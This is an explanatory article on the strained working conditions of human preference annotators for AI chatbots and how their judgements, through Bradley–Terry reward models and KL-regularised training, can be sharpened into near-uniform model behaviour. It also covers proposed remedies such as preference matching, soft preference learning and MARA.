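In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the article quotes, reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One worker did ordinary preference annotation, which meant reading a prompt and two sample answers, choosing the answer that best fitted the guidelines, and marking any violations.

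Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 after six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per answer, sometimes more. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each, and described panic attacks and a lack of mental health support. Managers told Rebecca Jackson-Artis not to worry about time, complained within days that she was slow, and later told her to "just get the numbers done". In December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors on Gemini skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

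Some of the pressure on raters was to agree. When two raters scored the same case differently, they had to hold a "consensus meeting". One worker said the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answers. A dataset built this way would show high agreement but lose one of the two opinions, even if neither rater was tired.

Google told the Guardian that these ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the best account of people rating responses under strain describes judgements that never became training data. The account also relies on ten people who agreed to talk to a newspaper, so it cannot show how common their experience was among GlobalLogic's raters, of whom about 1,500 remained in 2025.

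*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a larger study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also reports time pressure. It surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Both organisations campaign on these issues. The survey covers many kinds of data work, so it is better evidence about pace and pay than about preference ranking.

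Paying workers by the task adds unpaid hours to their work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of answers for the platform Outlier for about five hours a day. It also cites a 2022 study that found workers in the Global South were unpaid for an average of about 34% of their time on their platforms.

The jobs are insecure too. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 workers on Google's AI projects amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier complaint in which a team leader said GlobalLogic introduced a restrictive policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey. An annotator who fears dismissal may hesitate to defend an unusual judgement, though neither report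 covers ratings.

As early as 2023, raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Reports from 2026 suggest that poor conditions persist. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes the work as largely precarious and invisible, and The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinationals to protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing.

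Most of the evidence on distress concerns content moderation and safety labelling, in which people sort harmful material into categories, rather than preference ranking. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on Kenyan workers who train and moderate AI systems and also do the work behind sex chatbots. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) opens by describing the annotation that an AI system needs before it can write autopsy reports. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers study their own workplaces, 19 people from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany report on data work in general.

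Distress could still reach preference data in two ways. A person might moderate violent text in the morning and rank chatbot answers in the afternoon, or the preference tasks might themselves contain disturbing prompts. The Guardian's interviews include an example of each. Sawyer started by rating summaries and occasionally flagging extreme content, and later did only moderation. The worker who compared pairs of answers sometimes got prompts about the benefits of conscripting child soldiers. These two examples show that both routes exist, but not how much of a typical dataset they affect.

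Working conditions also vary widely. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), higher-tier training work is done by people including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees with a side job after hours. They may earn more than a moderator in Nairobi, but those who rank answers after a full day's work could still be tired.

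### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A careless annotator does not necessarily bias the data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion as one cause of poor annotation and model a careless judgement as a coin flip. If a share c of judgements is careful and the true chance of preferring A is p, then the data will show A winning with probability

c·p + (1 − c)/2

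Suppose that 60% of people would prefer A on careful reading and that annotators choose at random on one comparison in five. A then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58% of the time. The errors favour neither answer, so A stays ahead, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 58% more precise. The reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32, so training will move the model slightly less far from the reference model. Random errors therefore weaken the preference signal, but they don't make the model more uniform. They do more harm to rare preferences, because a dataset may contain too few comparisons that reveal one for the errors to cancel out.

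Liu and colleagues cite findings of noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise may be honest disagreement, which is hard to tell from error when no answer is objectively right.

Directional errors are more serious because they favour one kind of answer. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle for an answer that is good enough to get them past the question. A satisficing annotator might always pick the answer on the left. If the software shuffles the positions, that habit produces random choices. But if the annotator always picks the longer or more confident answer, shuffling will not help, because the shortcut depends on the text. If many tired annotators use the same shortcut, they will agree more often, so the data would look better on an agreement check even as they became less diverse.

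Preferring familiar text could be one such shortcut. Annotators who lack time to check an answer may rely more on how easily it reads, which would strengthen typicality bias. This is a guess, and there seems to be no published test of it on preference data.

The standard statistical model assumes this kind of shared error away. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what one has to believe for the Bradley–Terry formula to describe a crowd of annotators. Each annotator sees the answers' true rewards plus a personal bias, and the difference between a person's biases towards the two answers is an independent random draw, centred on zero. Now suppose that strain adds the same amount s to everyone's bias in favour of A. The probability of choosing A becomes

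P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + s)))

A reward model fitted to these choices learns a gap of r_A − r_B + s and cannot separate the difference in quality (r_A − r_B) from the effect of strain (s).

### Experiments on effort and time

The best controlled evidence that effort can bias errors in one direction comes from a different kind of annotation. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to find and enter the right ones.

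The people who faced this extra work made fewer corrections, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. These effects offset each other, leaving overall accuracy at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. But the errors now leaned towards agreeing with the machine, which a manager who tracked only accuracy would have missed.

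GlobalLogic's consensus meetings may create a similar incentive. If disagreeing with a colleague leads to a meeting, a rater with ten minutes per task has a reason to guess what the colleague will say.

In the same experiment, the time people spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). But in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI, slower people were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. Participants chose their own pace, and may have been slow because they were careful or because they were confused, so these results don't show how a shorter time limit would affect accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, possibly because it was only £0.75 or because people were already doing their best.

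The closest result on imposed time limits also concerns AI suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. Time pressure therefore skewed their errors towards the suggestion. It is still unknown whether hurried people also favour a particular kind of answer when they compare two chatbot replies without a suggestion. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs to randomly chosen groups with short and long time limits. The experiment would be cheap by the field's standards, but no one appears to have published it.

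### One greeting, three scores

Annotators can be unreliable even when they aren't rushed, tired or distressed. In a 1964 survey study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no settled opinion but replied anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such replies non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can sharply change the pattern of answers, but many preference forms, including HelpSteer3's, lack one.

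In *Position*, an ICML paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in preference data. They searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored answers to nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

That percentage is hard to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator had scored two different answers, and liking one more than the other is not inconsistent. An appendix reports a rate of about 55% for a much wider set of 43,933 pairs. That rate probably has the same flaw, because PRISM shows people several models' answers to their opening message, so many of those pairs may simply record a preference.

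The researchers also isolated 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person greeted a model with "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 the first time and 15 the second. These cases show that such reversals happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they come from pairs that had already failed the consistency test.

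Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand.

| Their classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the person has no real preference) | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (the person forms a view on the spot, and forms it differently next time) | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (the person misread or misunderstood the task) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
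| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with the user about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

These labels can't be confirmed from the scores alone. A person who gave the greeting 10 points may have had no opinion, clicked without looking, or compared it with a livelier greeting beside it. This matters for variety because a model trained on such scores could end up representing one person's day-to-day inconsistency as a difference in taste between people.

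The figure most relevant to safety comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. The team divided how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they varied among random selections of requests. It then excluded the less consistent half of the annotators, those with the highest ratios. For each request, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". When only the more consistent half voted, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests. An appendix gives counts instead of a percentage, with 17 requests flipping when the team kept only the more consistent annotators and 11 when it kept only the less consistent ones.

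The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction instead of averaging out. But their measure may class careful annotators as inconsistent. An annotator who gives a worried parent's question about self-harm a 5 and a request for dangerous methods a 95 will look inconsistent on that theme, while one who gives everything about self-harm a 90 will look consistent and have a higher average. Part of the 13-point difference could therefore come from some annotators judging the topic and others judging the specific request, rather than from errors.

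The simplest objection to the study is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, and that they depend on the wording and subject of the prompt. This is evidence against a few lazy annotators causing the problem, but it is weaker evidence against lapses, because a tired person can pass a check and click through a greeting an hour later. The team attributes some of the 44 cases to people who probably had not read the answer.

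The study did not measure strain, and the team had no records of how long people had worked, what they had read beforehand or how they felt. The study found that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the inconsistency, so screening out certain kinds of people would not remove it. The inconsistency could come from a person's state at the time, but it could just as well come from ambiguous questions or chance.

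### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the physicist Elena Kopteva and the mathematician and psychologist Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain shifts annotators' choices in a specific direction. They define rater state as an annotator's mood, attention and self-control at the moment of judging. Most researchers who study annotator bias look at who the annotators are, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether the same annotator would choose differently in a different state.

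They predict that people under sustained strain will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, echo the user's emotional language and delay practical advice, a pattern they call "survival level emotional authenticity". If someone whose partner had just left asked for help, a model that had learned this pattern would begin with several sentences about how much that must hurt and would be slow to suggest calling a friend.

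The argument draws on two lines of psychological research. People often judge how good something is partly by how they feel, so a distressed annotator may judge an answer partly by whether it feels comforting. Attachment theory also holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. Neither line of research involved people who compare chatbot answers for strangers. Distress could also have the opposite effect, since prolonged exposure to suffering leaves some people numb, and a numb or hurried annotator might prefer a short, businesslike answer. The mathematics below works for a shift in either direction.

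### How a small shift could grow

Let p₀ be the probability that a rested annotator prefers A, f the share of labels made under strain, and δ the change that strain makes to that probability. The probability in the whole dataset is then

p = (1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f·δ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case where rested annotators split evenly between A and B, 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability of choosing A by 0.15. Since 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, A wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between A and B rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

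The ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the odds of giving A instead of B rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give A 77% of the time. The table also shows the smaller of the paper's two illustrative shifts and the same calculation for a more extreme case.

| Labels made under strain | Change in each | A's share of the data | Reward gap | Increase in A's odds at β = 0.1 | Increase in A's odds at β = 1 |
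|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 times | 1.04 times |
| 20% | 0.15 | 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 times | 1.13 times |
| 50% | 0.15 | 57.5% | 0.30 | 21 times | 1.35 times |

The paper acknowledges that its inputs are all invented for illustration. Nobody has measured f or δ in any preference dataset. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits this pair of answers exactly, but a real reward model has to fit many pairs at once and may smooth a small shift away or spread it to similar answers. The formula does show that a shift too small to notice in the labels can become large after training.

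This shift does not necessarily make the model more uniform. If the reference model gave A only 23% of the time, the same threefold rise in the odds would bring the two answers to about 50% each, making the output more varied. Strain on annotators narrows the model's behaviour when it favours what the model already tends to do, or when the shift is large enough to push a rare way of answering well past an even split. The paper is about bias and makes no specific claim about variety.

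### Why a thousand annotators may count as 48

The average shift from strained judgements depends only on f and δ, so a larger workforce would not reduce it. Annotators who share conditions also provide less information than their number suggests.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey sampling. Suppose that 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, each with its own managers, schedule and material, and that each gives one judgement. Let ρ be the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group. The effective number of independent annotators is the actual number divided by

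1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the size of a group. With n = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and 1,000 annotators are worth about 48 independent ones.

The reason is that shared working conditions partly shape the judgements of everyone in a group. If a group has just spent a week on messages about abuse, that week affects both its first member's judgement and its second's. Hiring more people into the same five groups barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 5/0.1, or 50, however large the groups become. Adding new groups with different conditions would raise that limit.

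Grouping annotators might create a shared bias, and it also makes that bias harder to detect. It doesn't change the expected shift from strain. If strain moves the average from 50% to 53%, it does so whether the strained annotators all sit in one office or are spread across the world. With 1,000 independent annotators, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is about 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift is just about visible. With 48, the standard error is about 7.2 points, which is too large to distinguish the same shift from noise.

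The value of ρ among preference annotators is unknown, and 0.1 is a guess. Groups of the necessary size exist. An estimate in The Nation (2025) put the number of Google's AI contract workers at up to 12,000, across seven to ten contractors. But people employed by the same contractor may do different work under different supervisors. They may also agree simply because one answer is better, which is not a problem.

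The usual quality checks would not help much in detecting a bias that annotators share. These annotators agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their choices will do well when developers test it on more of their choices. Developers could detect the bias only by comparing these choices with judgements from people who worked under different conditions.

### Predictions, rival explanations and a planned pilot

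The hypothesis makes five predictions, which require different kinds of data.

| | Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers | Companies' records of individual annotators |
| 2 | The emotional pattern is strongest in answers about trauma, loneliness and loss, and weakest in answers to neutral questions | Any available chat model |
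| 3 | Models whose annotators differed in background and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones | Models with known differences in annotation |
| 4 | On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice than models trained under standard conditions | Models with known differences in annotation |
| 5 | When a prompt is borderline, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively where others give a formulaic refusal | Models with known differences in annotation |

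Only the first prediction is about annotators; the rest are about finished models, whose behaviour has many possible causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list four other possible explanations. A company may have made its model emotionally engaging on purpose. Features such as a voice may make a model seem warmer. Users may read feelings into text that has none. System prompts (standing instructions from the developer) or later training may override or weaken the emotional habits a model learned from preferences. Models can also differ because of the text they first learned from. Several of these causes could operate together with the annotators' state.

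The second prediction is especially weak evidence of strain, because rested annotators would probably also prefer more comfort in an answer about a death than in one about spreadsheet formulas. The paper contrasts that prediction with a model that has become equally warmer on every topic, but few developers would want such a model. The paper concedes that this test can detect the pattern but can't show that the annotators' state caused it.

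The paper describes a planned pilot on three versions of Tülu 3, an openly released 8-billion-parameter model, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, giving 3,000 answers in all. The prompts would be split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. Software would measure, for example, how early the first validating sentence appears and the number of validating sentences per piece of practical advice.

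The pilot can show whether these measurements are reliable and whether they change from one training stage to the next. It can't test the effect of strain on annotators, because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used for Tülu 3's preference training. The 30 September 2026 version of the paper still describes the pilot as a plan, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Most of the records that could settle this question are private. Public preference datasets rarely show what an annotator read earlier that day, how long they had been working, when they took breaks or whether they also did safety labelling. If a dataset has timestamps and identifies its annotators, researchers could look for choices that drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the hypothesis would lose support if no drift appeared, or if the drift disappeared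 after controlling for changes in topic, model version and guidelines.

Even a clear drift in annotators' judgments could have other causes, since people also learn the task and get bored with it. A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of stress by randomly assigning annotators to neutral or stressful conditions before they judge the same pairs. Deliberately exposing people to distressing material would need ethical review because it could retraumatise them. Testing time pressure or long sessions would carry less risk, and could show whether strained annotators merely make more mistakes or make the same ones as each other.

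## How does training turn a small majority into near-uniform behaviour?

A slight shift in strained annotators' choices can cause a large change in a model, and the same arithmetic applies to honest majorities. Even if a dataset records exactly how many people prefer each of two answers, and the reward model reproduces those proportions perfectly, the trained model may still give one answer almost every time.

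With two possible answers, the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty reduces to one line:

odds in the trained model = odds in the reference model × (odds among annotators)^(1/β)

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the other answer's probability. The rule holds because the Bradley–Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the annotators' odds, and the ideal solution divides that gap by β and then exponentiates the result.

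### Two worked examples

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer coffee to tea and the reference model suggests each equally often. The odds of coffee are 1.5 among annotators and 1 in the reference model. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are also 1.5, so it suggests coffee 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it suggests coffee 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model suggests coffee for other majorities and values of β.

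| β | 51% of people prefer coffee | 60% prefer coffee | 80% prefer coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Now suppose that 60% of annotators prefer tea, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time, perhaps because coffee came up more often in the text it learned from. The odds of coffee are 9 in the reference model and 2/3 among annotators. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are 9 × 2/3 = 6, so training only reduces how often it suggests coffee from 90% to about 86%, even though a clear majority of annotators prefer tea.

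A weaker penalty (a smaller β) lets the model move further from the reference model. At β = 0.18 the model suggests the two drinks about equally often, at 0.1 it suggests coffee 13.5% of the time, and at 0.05 only 0.3%. At about 0.16 it matches the 40% of people who prefer coffee, but that value works only for this question. If the reference model gave two answers equally often, the trained model would match a 60 to 40 vote at a β of 1. A training run normally uses one β for all prompts.

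Values of β from different papers are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

### Conflicting preferences

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the two-answer rule for RLHF and DPO and explained its consequences for groups who disagree. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, the 80% majority in the table becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

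The result assumes that the reward model fits the vote exactly and that training reaches its optimum. The 80% example also assumes that the reference model gives both answers equal probability. An appendix extends the rule to more than two answers. The paper uses a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards reproduced those shares, a model that started with equal probability on all four options and was trained at β = 0.1 would choose the higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

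The same sharpening can hurt problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that kept the 60 to 40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. A model trained with β = 0.1 has about a 16% chance of doing so.

Training removes harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms when people hardly care which one a model uses, only if the penalty for departing from the reference model is very weak. At β = 0.1, a 51% majority grows to just 60%. If people are exactly indifferent, the synonyms keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

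*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of one in a million meets this condition, though hardly any user will see it, so the proof doesn't contradict the argument above.

### A lopsided reference model

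Xiao and colleagues trace preference collapse to the reference model. They mostly work at β = 1, where training doesn't exaggerate the majority, and assume that the model can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum and that the reward model reflects people's preferences perfectly. Even then, the trained model matches the split in people's preferences only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. If the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time and 60% of people prefer tea, the trained model still suggests coffee 98.5% of the time. This collapse can suppress a majority's preference as easily as a minority's. Xiao and colleagues show that it can happen even with a KL penalty, whereas Raheja and Pochhi associate it with training that has none.

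To test how strongly reference models favour one answer over another, the team generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities that the reference versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B assigned to them. One answer very often had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

The team suspects that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. If so, the measurement exaggerates the problem. For example, a model might suggest tea half the time, in many different long sentences, and coffee the other half, always in the same short sentence. Each tea sentence would be much less probable than the coffee sentence, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the model overwhelmingly prefers coffee.

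### Preference matching

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Training maximises

average reward + entropy of the model's answers

where entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) and is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The optimum is proportional to exp(r), with no reference model and no β. In both coffee and tea examples it reproduces the vote exactly. The team also proved that, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, no other bonus that depends on the model's own probabilities does this for every set of rewards.

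In practice, the reference model had also kept the text readable. With plain preference matching, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344, and its answers no longer read like natural language. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that was not trained on such strings may give some of them high scores. The team therefore limited the entropy bonus to text to which the reference model gave a high enough probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

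They trained both models on the HH comparisons. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, with the likelihood threshold at 0.3.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average length of answers | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The model came closer to the preferences it was supposed to match, but its answers more than doubled in length. The method was also meant to raise entropy, but entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold. The team suggests that the threshold may concentrate the model on text to which the reference model already assigns high probability. The divergence compares the probabilities of two particular texts, so the problem with length affects it too.

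The paper's largest reported improvement, 41% for OPT-1.3B, comes from β = 0.1. The experiments divide the rewards by β, so the target there is a heavily sharpened version of the preferences. At β = 1, where the target matches the original preferences, the best improvement for OPT-1.3B was 24%.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but change how much it matters. A KL penalty is equivalent to two bonuses:

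−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's answers

One bonus is for variety and the other is for text that the reference model finds likely. In ordinary training, β sets the size of both. Lowering β to let the model learn more from annotators therefore also removes most of the bonus for variety. Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, λ, and the two-answer rule becomes

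odds in the trained model = (odds in the reference model)^(β/λ) × (odds among annotators)^(1/λ)

Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary training, while λ = 1 and β = 0 gives preference matching. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, if 60% of people prefer coffee and the reference model suggests it 50% of the time, the trained model suggests it 60% of the time. If 40% prefer coffee and the reference model suggests it 90% of the time, the trained model suggests it 45% of the time, compared with 86% under ordinary training at β = 1.

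The method works with DPO after a small change to the loss: λ multiplies the trained model's log-probabilities, and β multiplies the reference model's. The optimum is the ordinary DPO model with a temperature of λ/β applied to whole answers instead of to one token at a time. Raising this temperature makes unusual answers more likely without making each next word more erratic.

The paper illustrates the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Mistral-7B trained with ordinary DPO kept writing about a Dr. Amelia and a sick father. At a token temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft preference learning with λ/β = 2 produced different names and relatives in mostly fluent prose. The team then compared the methods on nine pairs of measures, one of quality and one of diversity. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than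 DPO with a higher token temperature on all nine pairs. On six of them, it also beat every sampling method the team tried.

In mathematics, the benefit of training for more variety depended on the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Soft preference learning needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's results with 128. But DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and models trained for more variety did worse when they had only one attempt. On multiple-choice tests, the models trained for more variety were less overconfident at similar accuracy.

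The best results came from values of λ between β and 1, so the models that produced them did not reproduce the vote. In the doctor stories, β was 0.1 and λ was 0.2, which would turn a 60% majority into 88% and an 80% majority into 99.9%. At higher values of λ, the models represented preferences more evenly, but the quality of their answers declined.

### Is the objective built to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the argument from human preferences to rewards of any kind. They calculate what a perfectly trained model would do and conclude that, under common settings, it would give a narrow range of answers. If they are right, more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring a model closer to that narrow range.

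Unequal rewards narrow the target when β is small. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely in the reference model makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalances, whatever β is. If an automatic check gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another in the reference model stays 15 times rarer.

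"Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes what happens when rewards are unequal and β is small. It fits less well when rewards are equal, because the optimum then preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers, and is narrow only if the reference model was already narrow.

In one of the paper's experiments, part of the collapse must have come from the training process, because the optimum cannot fully explain it. The team trained a small Qwen model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but the others apparently settled on 2. The optimum would have kept the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it could never have made 2 the favourite.

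The team's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. The developer chooses a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

One change to training gives a rare answer a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity, so all answers that pass a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. But it would not make a model's answers match the split in people's opinions. If coffee and tea both passed the threshold, they would get equal shares whether 51% or 80% of people preferred coffee.

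The team also used a reward model to train a small chat model on real users' prompts, then tested the chat model on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO are ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| | Score from a different reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
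| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) describes MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". The scores support the quality claim, but answers remained less varied in meaning than before training. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the 4.62 clearly differs from the others. In this test, ordinary training made wording more varied and left the number of distinct kinds of answer about the same.

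### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The KL divergence between two models depends on which comes first. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it lets a model concentrate on one high-reward region, whereas forward KL pushes a model to cover every region its target covers. The textbook also credits reverse KL with helping models keep what they already know, which is separate from how much their answers to one prompt vary.

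Some researchers blame this property for mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes approximating forward KL within groups of sampled answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls that choice a "neglected key" to preserving diversity when automatic checks supply the reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL misses parts of a target mainly when the model is too simple to represent all of it, and large language models are very flexible. If the target is 98% coffee, a model that matches it perfectly will suggest coffee 98% of the time, whether training minimises forward or reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this with an example in which ordinary KL-penalised training, given a suitable reward, exactly recovers a target with two separate peaks.

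Using forward KL as the penalty does change the target. Its optimum is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − R(x, y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this optimum also concentrates on the best answer when the reward gap is large relative to β. But the formula implies that it concentrates much more slowly. These are the figures for a 60% majority and an indifferent reference model.

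| β | Coffee's share with the usual penalty | Coffee's share with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9999% | 98.8% |

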